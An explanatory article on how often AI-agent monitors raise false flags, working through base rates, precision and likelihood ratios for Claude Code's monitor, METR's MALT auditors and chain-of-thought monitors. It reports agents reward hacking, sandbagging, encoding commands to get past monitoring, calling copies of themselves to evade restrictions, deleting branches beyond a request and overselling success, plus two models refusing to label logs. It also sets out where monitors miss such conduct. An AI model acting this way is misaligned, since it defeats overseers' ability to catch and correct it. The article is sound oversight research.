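# Oversight flags that become too common to be informative

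## What is an oversight flag, and when does it carry information?

An oversight flag is any signal that marks an item for attention. Examples include a monitor's alert about an AI agent's action, a prompt asking a person to approve the agent's next step, and a label on an AI-generated picture. Hospitals, industrial plants and computer security teams used flags long before AI agents existed, because they too had far more happening than anyone could look at. In a case described in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts to go through when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). No small team can read that much, so something has to pick out the parts worth a person's time.

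A flag carries information only to the extent that bad items receive it more often than harmless ones. That difference can shrink as flags become common. Even if it doesn't, the people who should be reading the flags may stop reading them.

### A monitor for a coding agent

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it originally showed an approval prompt before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts.

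The replacement is a monitor. Low-risk steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead unchecked. Everything else goes to a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's commentary, so that commentary cannot sway the decision. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer. Only if the filter flags the action does the model review it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The monitor is meant to catch cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

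Anthropic tried the monitor on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second look added, the monitor flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. (Fifty-two is a small sample. 17% of it is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.)

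Most monitors can be adjusted to trade missed bad items against false flags. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe the usual mechanism in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. The monitor gives each message it checks a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over several runs, and raises a flag at the first message whose score reaches a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor chooses the threshold, taking into account how many false flags people have time to review. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more harmless ones. Any threshold loses some information, because a score of 10 and a score that barely reaches the threshold produce the same flag. Medical testing loses information in the same way when a graded result is reduced to positive or negative, and according to *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, information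 theory can show how much is lost.

### Measuring a flag

The *base rate* is the share of all items that are truly bad. The *detection rate* is the share of bad items that carry a flag, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that carry one. The *flag rate* is the share of all items with a flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly bad. Doctors call the detection rate *sensitivity* and call precision *positive predictive value*. Machine-learning papers call the detection rate *recall*.

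Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

flag rate r = b·d + (1 − b)·f

precision p = b·d / r

The base rate appears in both formulas, so precision depends on where a monitor is used as well as on how good it is. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* makes this point about blood tests. Sensitivity is measured among people already known to be ill, whereas a clinician has a test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill, which depends strongly on how common the disease is. Claude Code's full monitor would have a precision of about 68% if one in 100 checked actions were dangerous, and about 17% if one in 1,000 were. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular score calculated partly from precision, because misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark designed to study it.

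The *likelihood ratio* takes the base rate out. It is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, d / f, and it works on odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the rule, a form of Bayes' formula:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that bad and harmless items carry the flag equally often, so a reader learns nothing from it. The absence of a flag has its own likelihood ratio, (1 − d) / (1 − f), and a smaller value means that a clean result does more to lower the odds that an item is bad. Because neither ratio contains the base rate, *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* recommends them for comparing tests across populations.

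*Mutual information* puts the flag and its absence into one number. It is the average amount of uncertainty, in bits, that goes away when someone learns whether an item carries a flag:

mutual information = H(b) − r·H(p) − (1 − r)·H(m)

Here m is the share of unflagged items that are bad, and H(x) = −x·log₂x − (1 − x)·log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability x.

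All of this assumes that someone can say which items are bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three simulated reviewers, each a language model given a different temperament, label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more on ordinary traffic, but any published detection rate still depends on someone's judgment of what counts as bad.

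The false-flag rate also depends on the unit being counted. Claude Code's 0.4% is a rate per action. If the errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless checked actions would contain at least one false flag about a third of the time.

### Ten thousand sessions, three settings

Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions and 100 of them are bad, a base rate of 1%. It can set its monitor strictly, loosely or somewhere in between.

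| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Bad sessions with a flag | 70 | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless sessions with a flag | 99 | 495 | 4,950 |
| All flags | 169 | 585 | 5,049 |
| Precision | 41% | 15% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 70 | 18 | 2 |
| Bad sessions without a flag | 30 of 9,831 | 10 of 9,415 | 1 of 4,951 |
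| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.009 |

The numbers are invented, but the middle column is close to measured results. At a 5% false-positive rate, Hall and Thompson's best AI auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (an agent cheating on the scoring of its task) and around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). The likelihood ratio for sandbagging is therefore about 16.

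Before any flag, the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 99. In the strict column, a flag multiplies those odds by 70, which gives 70 to 99, or a 41% chance (70 out of 169). In the loose column, a flag only doubles them. The loose setting catches the most bad sessions of the three, but its flag is the least informative. A reviewer who opens a loosely flagged session has a 2% chance of finding something wrong, compared with 1% for a session picked at random.

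Mutual information gives a slightly different comparison. Before any flag, the uncertainty about whether a session is harmful is only 0.081 bits, because 99 in 100 sessions are harmless. The strict monitor removes 43% of that uncertainty, the middle one 41% and the loose one 11%. Anyone who had to work with the strict and middle settings would be surprised that they score so closely, because the middle one finds 20 more bad sessions and raises 396 more false flags.

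Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed session does, and the formula doesn't include harm. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* traces this way of measuring diagnosis to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who offered mutual information as a substitute for harms and benefits that were too hard to estimate. The review of information theory in clinical testing suggests mutual information may be the best single index of a test. That seems too strong for oversight, where one deleted production database can outweigh a great many wasted readings. Mutual information is a decent way to check whether a flag carries any information, but it is a poor guide to where to set the threshold.

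### When the missing flag is the useful one

Most of the loose monitor's value is in the sessions it doesn't flag. A loose flag doubles the odds that a session is bad, while the absence of one divides them by 50. Of the 4,951 sessions without a flag, only one is bad. The strict setting leaves about twice as many sessions unflagged, and 30 of them are bad. The loose monitor is therefore the better choice for an organisation that wants to know which sessions it can safely skip, even though its flags are hardly worth reading one by one.

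Claude Code's fast filter, for example, raises a flag with a likelihood ratio of about 11. That is too weak to justify interrupting anybody, but the filter lets more than nine in ten harmless actions through at once, so a slower model has far fewer to review. Among the actions that the filter flags, the slower model keeps the flag on about 89% of the dangerous ones and under 5% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 19. Multiplying the two ratios gives roughly 208 for both stages together. They can be multiplied here only because the second ratio was measured on actions that the first stage had already flagged. If two monitors with the same blind spot were tested separately, multiplying their ratios would greatly overstate how well they work together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the stages in which OpenAI checks its own agents: probes that read a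 model's internal activity, then a model that reviews, then an investigating agent, then a further automated investigation, and finally people.

Ruling items out depends heavily on the detection rate, and a very high detection rate is hard to verify. If the loose monitor caught 95% of bad sessions instead of 99%, it would leave five bad sessions unflagged instead of one. On a test set of 52 dangerous actions, the size of Anthropic's, the 95% monitor would miss two or three, while the 99% monitor would miss one or none.

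### Three different failures

People use "too many flags" for at least three problems, and a fix for one of them can do nothing for the others.

Low precision alone does not make a flag uninformative. The loose setting produces 98 false flags in every 100 and the middle setting produces 85, but the middle setting's flags are still useful. A reviewer who works through them finds a bad session about once in every six or seven tries, compared with once in a hundred without them. Lower precision does mean that reviewers must check more flags to find each bad session, and the number rises further when misbehaviour is rare. The monitor's operator can reduce this work by raising the threshold, adding a second stage, or giving the monitor better evidence. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer from a US government health agency, similarly recommends that hospitals cut inconsequential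 alerts and let only the severe ones interrupt.

A flag can also be accurate and appear on nearly everything. Claude Code's original prompt appeared before every shell command, and it was always correct that a command was waiting to run. But it couldn't help distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones, because both carried it, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and its mutual information with danger was zero. Precision equals b·d / r, and d cannot exceed 1, so a flag on 95% of items can raise a 1% chance of trouble to at most 1.05%. Making such a flag more accurate cannot help, because it has no errors to correct. It has to mark something different. Auto mode, for example, flags commands that go beyond what the user asked for, rather than all commands. Where nearly everything must be flagged, the few unflagged items may be the ones to check.

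Some flags carry information but go unread. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans, it had a vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Everything a tester needed was on the screen. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the exact figure may not carry over. If it did, the middle setting's 90 true flags would lead to about 12 stopped sessions. Greater monitor accuracy alone cannot fix this. The remedy has to change how flags are reviewed, through fewer interruptions, a different reviewer or a different moment for the question.

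The three can look identical from the outside. Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many click without reading. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone cannot show it, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a reviewer who read every word would also have approved nearly all of them. Only the planted command showed that people were missing things.

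One failure can also cause another. PSNet describes clinicians who see so many meaningless alerts that they start ignoring the critical ones too, so a fault in the monitor leads to a fault in how people read its alerts. Turan makes the same point with two imaginary guards for a coding agent, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. Turan argues that the second guard's reviewer is clicking by habit by the three-hundredth routine approval and lets the one malicious action through, even though most people would call that guard safer.

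## How many flags will be false when misbehaviour is rare?

Nearly all flags will be false when misbehaviour is rare, unless the monitor hardly ever flags anything harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes a well-known version of this argument in computer security. It works out how accurate an intrusion detection system (a program that reads a network's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in) would have to be before anyone should believe its alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging a result by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

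### Two break-ins a day

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and about two dozen users, which could log around 1,000,000 records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of attacks, that each would leave traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

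Suppose the system catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. The officer then gets three alarms on an average day, two true and one false, so precision is about 67%. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision falls to 58%. At that detection rate, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the system wrongly flags fewer than one harmless event in about 71,000. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would give the officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, a precision of at most 2%.

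The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. Halving the detection rate from 100% to 50% only lowers precision from 67% to 50%, whereas a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate lowers it to 17%. Any detector worth installing catches a decent share of intrusions, so its detection rate has limited room to improve, but false-positive rates can differ by factors of thousands.

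One false alarm a day is easy to check, but Axelsson believed that the officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if their precision was low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version published a year later, supports this with studies of operators in power stations and other plants, but concedes that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. An event flagged with even 2% precision is a thousand times more likely to be an intrusion than an event picked at random, but the officer has to check 50 flagged events to find one intrusion.

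Users can learn almost nothing about how good the detector is from a quiet day. With 70% detection, the detector misses about 0.6 intrusions a day among nearly 100,000 unflagged events, so an unflagged event is almost certainly harmless. But if the detector were broken and never raised an alarm, 99.998% of unflagged events would still be harmless.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in break-ins. This reasoning only partly applies to AI agents. The agents that generate the log data are also the ones that might misbehave, so ten times as many agents should produce roughly ten times as much misbehaviour, and the base rate should stay about the same. The base rate would fall if the data grew without more misbehaviour, for instance if an operator started checking every file an agent reads.

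### How low the false-positive rate has to be

The same reasoning works for any monitor. With b, d and f as before, let p now be the lowest precision that an organisation will accept. The requirement is:

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f) ≥ p

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives p·(1 − b)·f ≤ b·d·(1 − p), and therefore:

f ≤ b·d·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − b))

Suppose one session in 100,000 is bad, the monitor detects 90% of bad sessions, and the target precision is 50%. The limit on the false positive rate is then 0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.99999), or about 0.000009, so the monitor can wrongly flag at most one harmless session in roughly 110,000. The table gives the limit for other cases, all with 90% detection.

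| Base rate | To make 10% of flags true | To make 50% true | To make 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The middle column shows that, as a rule of thumb, a flag is as likely to be true as false only when the monitor flags harmless items about as rarely as bad items occur.

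Published monitors have false-positive rates far above what the bottom row requires. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, compares several language models as monitors at the same threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless transcripts, Qwen 3.5 Flash 3.5% and GPT-5 Nano 35%. Even the 2.2% rate is more than two thousand times too high for a flag to have a 50% chance of being true when one session in 100,000 is bad. Claude Code's two-stage monitor has a lower false-positive rate of 0.4%, but if it checked items with that base rate, only about one flag in 480 would be true.

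It would be hard to confirm that a monitor met the limit. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.000009, a tester would need about 330,000 harmless sessions without a false flag, and someone would have to check that they were all harmless. A test of 1,000 harmless sessions without a false flag would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%.

An organisation doesn't have to insist on 50%. If a missed session could mean a wiped database, reading 100 flags to find one true one may be well worth it. The limit then relaxes to about one in 1,100, which is still stricter than any of the rates above.

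### Many checks in one session

A monitor that checks every step of a session has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n harmless steps is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each step of a harmless session independently has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, a 200-step session has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one. To keep false flags to no more than 1% of harmless sessions of that length, an operator needs a rate of about one in 20,000 per step. Meeting the limit of one session in 110,000 would take a rate of roughly one in 22 million per step.

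Errors are rarely independent in practice, which reduces the number of sessions that get a false flag. Raghav (2026) measured this effect in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, using an experiment in which one AI agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that its operator has told it to keep. A probe of the model's internal activity scores each call before the model writes anything. Raghav chose a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in control sessions, where nobody asked for the secret. Sessions in which the agent came under pressure but never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of those sessions would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because false flags tend to cluster in the same sessions.

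Clustering helps a little, but an operator who halted each session at its first flag would still have stopped most of the agents that kept the secret. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, which flagged only about one in 20 of the sessions without a leak. It caught 26% of the leaking sessions, whereas the looser threshold had caught 82% of the leaking calls. The strict threshold was also sensitive to the data used to set it. When Raghav set it on the sessions used to train the probe, it flagged 29% of the non-leaking test sessions instead of 5%.

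Repeated checks also help detection if the misbehaviour lasts. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of noticing each step of a ten-step sabotage, it will notice at least one step 97% of the time. A single command that deletes a database gives the monitor one chance to catch it, however long the session is, while every harmless step before it adds another chance of a false flag.

### Testing AI auditors on transcripts that people have labelled

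METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to find out how accurate its monitors were. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, judged 1,014 harmless and found some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676.

METR found only 103 transcripts in which a model had cheated without being prompted to, and no unprompted case of severe sandbagging. For most of its sandbagging examples, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks, then had another model remove the instruction from the written reasoning. METR warns that such staged cases are often obvious, so a monitor may do worse against an agent that hides its intentions well.

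METR scored its monitors at a 5% false-positive rate because it estimated that its researchers could handle no more than about that many false flags during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR calculated these figures from reviewed transcripts only. It presumed the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts harmless, but expects about 6% of them to be mislabelled. A perfect monitor would flag those, so it would appear to have a false-positive rate of around 6% on that set.

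Hall and Thompson reran the tests a year later. They kept METR's prompt to keep the results comparable, used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano again, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky things that agents had done for real users. At the same 5%, their best auditors clearly improved on METR's 87% for reward hacking but, at about 80%, barely improved on its 78% for sandbagging.

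METR's own results suggest why. Hiding the agent's chain of thought from the monitor made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code, but it clearly hurt the detection of sandbagging, which may leave traces only in the chain of thought. An agent that pretends to be a weaker model can produce a transcript that looks like a weaker model's honest attempt, leaving even a newer auditor with no evidence to find.

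Hall and Thompson conclude that trying harder to catch every real problem means sifting through more false alarms. The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate of misbehaviour, which cannot be estimated from MALT. METR collected its cases by searching for odd scores and suspicious keywords and by prompting for bad behaviour, and says the share of positive labels is not a meaningful base rate. If 62% of transcripts were bad, as in the reviewed part of MALT, and a monitor caught 87% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, 97% of its flags would be correct. If one transcript in 100 were bad, 15% of its flags would be correct.

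If a company runs 1,000,000 sessions and 1,000 of them contain sandbagging, auditors with Hall and Thompson's error rates would catch about 800 of those 1,000 and raise about 50,000 false flags. At ten minutes a flag, one person working full time would need more than four years to read them all, and about 200 sandbagging sessions would still be undetected.

Lowering the threshold may not catch the missed cases. METR found that its monitors seldom gave scores in the middle of their scale from 0 to 10. In one case, an agent asked to speed up a program instead slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of 1,000, and the model o4-mini gave the transcript a 0. A threshold low enough to flag that transcript would flag every other transcript too.

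### Counting misbehaviour without catching all of it

Hall and Thompson don't think the models they tested are a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but they do think the models are extremely useful for measuring how common it is. Both uses rely on the same flags. An auditor who wants to catch every bad session needs the monitor to be right about each one, while an auditor who only wants a total can accept wrong answers about individual sessions, as long as the error rates are known.

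The formula for the flag rate can be rewritten as r = f + b·(d − f). Solving it for the base rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 5% of good ones, and it flags 585 of 10,000 sessions, or 5.85%. The estimated share of bad sessions is (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 1%, or 100 sessions. Using the raw flag rate instead would overstate the number of bad sessions almost sixfold.

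The subtraction is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare, because the flag rate and the false-positive rate are then almost equal and a small error in either outweighs the difference between them. The table shows what an analyst would conclude about this monitor after assuming various false-positive rates, when the real one is 5%.

| True base rate | Assuming 4% | Assuming 4.9% | Assuming 5% | Assuming 5.1% | Assuming 6% |
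|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.15% | 1.12% | 1.00% | 0.88% | −0.18% |
| 0.1% | 1.26% | 0.22% | 0.10% | −0.02% | −1.09% |
| 0.001% | 1.16% | 0.12% | 0.001% | −0.12% | −1.19% |

At a base rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. At 0.1%, an error of a tenth of a point does the same. At one in 100,000, the estimate almost entirely reflects the analyst's error.

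On 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number METR reviewed, a measured false-positive rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, which makes the estimated base rate uncertain by about 1.6 points. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point would take around 180,000 harmless transcripts, and they would have to resemble the traffic the monitor will be used on. Errors in the detection rate matter far less. An analyst who assumed 80% instead of 90% would estimate a base rate of 1.13% in the first row instead of 1%.

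For rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people check a random sample of the flags. The share that are true is the precision, and precision × flag rate / detection rate gives the base rate without any assumption about false positives. If reviewers checked 200 of the 585 flags and found 31 true, the estimate would again be about 1%, with a range of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. Checking 200 flags takes much less reading than checking 180,000 transcripts.

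The detection rate is still uncertain, because testers usually measure it on misbehaviour they already know about. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts in its investigation of the agent swarm. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that the model would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. If a monitor catches 45% of bad sessions and the analyst believes it catches 90%, the true base rate is twice the estimate. It is safer to treat the count of confirmed flags as a minimum for the number of bad sessions.

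In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used flags to count misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research group where Zhang works. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric. In SWE-chat, it found severe cases of agents evading review in 1.9% of sessions and severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

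A false-positive rate of 2% would be enough to produce the 1.9% flag rate on SWE-chat, but the Transluce sessions are evidence that the judge's rate is lower. It flagged at most 0.1% of them, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the judge was about as reliable on SWE-chat, false flags explain only a small part of the 1.9%, though SWE-chat sessions may be harder to judge. Testing a judge on sessions with almost no misbehaviour is an easy and underrated way to put an upper limit on its false-positive rate.

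### When nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations need a base rate, but AI misbehaviour has no settled one. The rate differs between groups of users, as Zhang's figures show, and a single user accounted for almost half of the severe review-evasion cases. It also changes with each model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

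When a model misbehaves less often, a larger share of its flags are false. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions. If the base rate of misbehaviour falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of flags per 10,000 sessions only drops from 585 to about 510, but precision drops from 15% to under 2%. An organisation that tuned its monitor on last year's model could find that its flags had become nearly useless, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

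Still, a decision about a monitor seldom needs an exact base rate. Turning the earlier limit around gives the lowest base rate at which a monitor reaches a target precision:

b ≥ p·f / (p·f + (1 − p)·d)

For the same monitor to reach a target precision of 50%, the base rate must be at least 5.3%, or one session in 19. Most flags will be false whether the true rate is 2% or 0.02%. Once a monitor is running, checking a sample of its flags gives a direct estimate of its precision, even if the base rate is unknown.

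The objection applies more strongly to comparisons over time. If confirmed flags fall by half after a new model arrives, the count alone can't show whether the model misbehaves half as often or hides its misbehaviour twice as well. METR raises the possibility that agents could learn to hide their intentions better, and if they do, a falling flag rate would look like progress even if misbehaviour had not fallen.

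The base rate is hardest to know for the gravest acts, which nobody may have seen yet. Finding none in 10,000 carefully checked sessions is compatible with any base rate up to about one in 3,300. At that upper limit, a monitor with the same error rates as Claude Code's would have a precision of about 6%. At a base rate of one in a million, its precision would be 0.02%, or one true flag in nearly 5,000. The checks set no lower limit on the base rate, so an organisation that wants warning of such acts has to decide how many false flags it will read without knowing whether there is anything to find.

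## How informative are the flags of monitors that watch AI agents?

Flags from the best monitors are quite informative, at least on test sets. The likelihood ratio is about 16 for sandbagging flags from Hall and Thompson's best auditors, and about 208 for flags from Claude Code's two-stage monitor. But each ratio applies to one monitor watching particular models, and it can change when the agent changes, even if the monitor doesn't. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning catches less if the agent leaves out the important parts, and one that looks for unusual behaviour flags more when a new model behaves in new ways.

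### What a chain-of-thought monitor does

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads an agent's written reasoning and usually its actions. In March 2026 OpenAI described one that it runs on the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

For each session, the monitor receives everything the agent saw, every command it ran, and its chain of thought. It looks for signs of misalignment, such as an agent working around a restriction to finish its task. It then rates the session's severity, and the more severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get past monitoring, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

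An agent's reasoning helps a monitor because the same action can have an innocent or a guilty explanation. In a case Hall and Thompson describe, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem. It shared a software library with the program that graded it, and it edited the scoring function there. An edit like this could be a repair, but o3 had written in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct, and every auditor labelled the session as reward hacking.

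Severity is harder to judge. One of OpenAI's agents received hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, and eventually replied with fake user orders, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. A stricter judge could defend a high severity score, since the command would do the same damage whether the agent was confused or attacking.

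The March account covered tens of millions of sessions. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none at the top level. These totals put a ceiling on the false-positive rate. False flags are part of all flags, so with r as the flag rate and b as the base rate:

f ≤ r / (1 − b)

Even if there were only ten million sessions and all 1,000 alerts were false, the monitor wrongly raised a moderate alert on at most about 0.01% of harmless sessions. That is far below the 5% false positive rate at which METR and Hall and Thompson scored their auditors.

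The totals contain almost no information about the detection rate. OpenAI did say that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, but this is a fairly easy test, since employees can only report what they notice. Zero top-level alerts in ten million sessions suggests that fewer than about one session in three million contains something the monitor would rate that highly, but it puts no limit on how common serious misbehaviour is that the monitor can't recognise.

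### How much the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much reading an agent's chain of thought helps a monitor. Monitorability means how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI built 13 evaluations across 24 environments, using three methods.

*Intervention* evaluations change something in the prompt and test whether the monitor can identify why the agent's behaviour changed. Testers might add a hint, such as a line in which a Stanford professor suggests answer B. Suppose the agent answers B in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then accounts for (60 − 30) / 60, or half, of the hinted runs that end in B, although nobody can tell which half. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it reports the hint in at least half of those runs.

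*Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. *Outcome-property* evaluations use behaviour that testers can confirm from the result. For example, an agent might face a coding task that it can pass only by cheating, and the monitor has to predict from the agent's reasoning or actions whether it cheated.

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean²:

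g-mean² = d × (1 − f)

Here d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. The score leaves out the base rate, so it is useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how many flags will be true. A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.81, the same as one that catches 82% and wrongly flags 1%. If one session in 1,000 is bad, 0.9% of the first monitor's flags will be true, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

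OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitoring an agent's chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitors also did better when they reasoned for longer, and the extra reasoning helped them more when they could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low.

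OpenAI also found that a small model that reasons for longer can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This takes more computing and sometimes sacrifices a little capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. An organisation with too many false flags could also try to improve its flags by changing the agent instead of the monitor.

These evaluations can mislead when misbehaviour is rare. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains an apparent fall in OpenAI's ability to detect sandbagging during one model's training. The evaluation ran each question 30 times with a change meant to induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, then kept every question on which the change seemed to have any effect. Late in training, the change had mostly stopped working, but chance alone can make about half of the unaffected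 questions look affected. The monitor was therefore marked down for missing sandbagging that had not happened.

The solution was to use 60% of the runs to choose questions with an effect clearly larger than chance, then calculate the score from the remaining 40%. After about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of questions qualified, so OpenAI could no longer report a reliable score.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem in the coding tasks. Testers try to make a task impossible by taking a known solution and requiring one many times shorter. In one case, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash found an honest solution with 93. If the evaluation counts that solution as cheating, a monitor that correctly doesn't flag it will appear to have missed a cheat.

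### When the reasoning becomes less revealing

A chain-of-thought monitor depends on what the agent writes. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on hard benchmarks. They present the ratings as a measure of ordinary behaviour, to be used alongside tests with models that deliberately hide their reasoning.

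Newer models are harder to monitor, according to developers' own reports collected in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. It can do much more without writing any reasoning, and it has much more control over what appears in its chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

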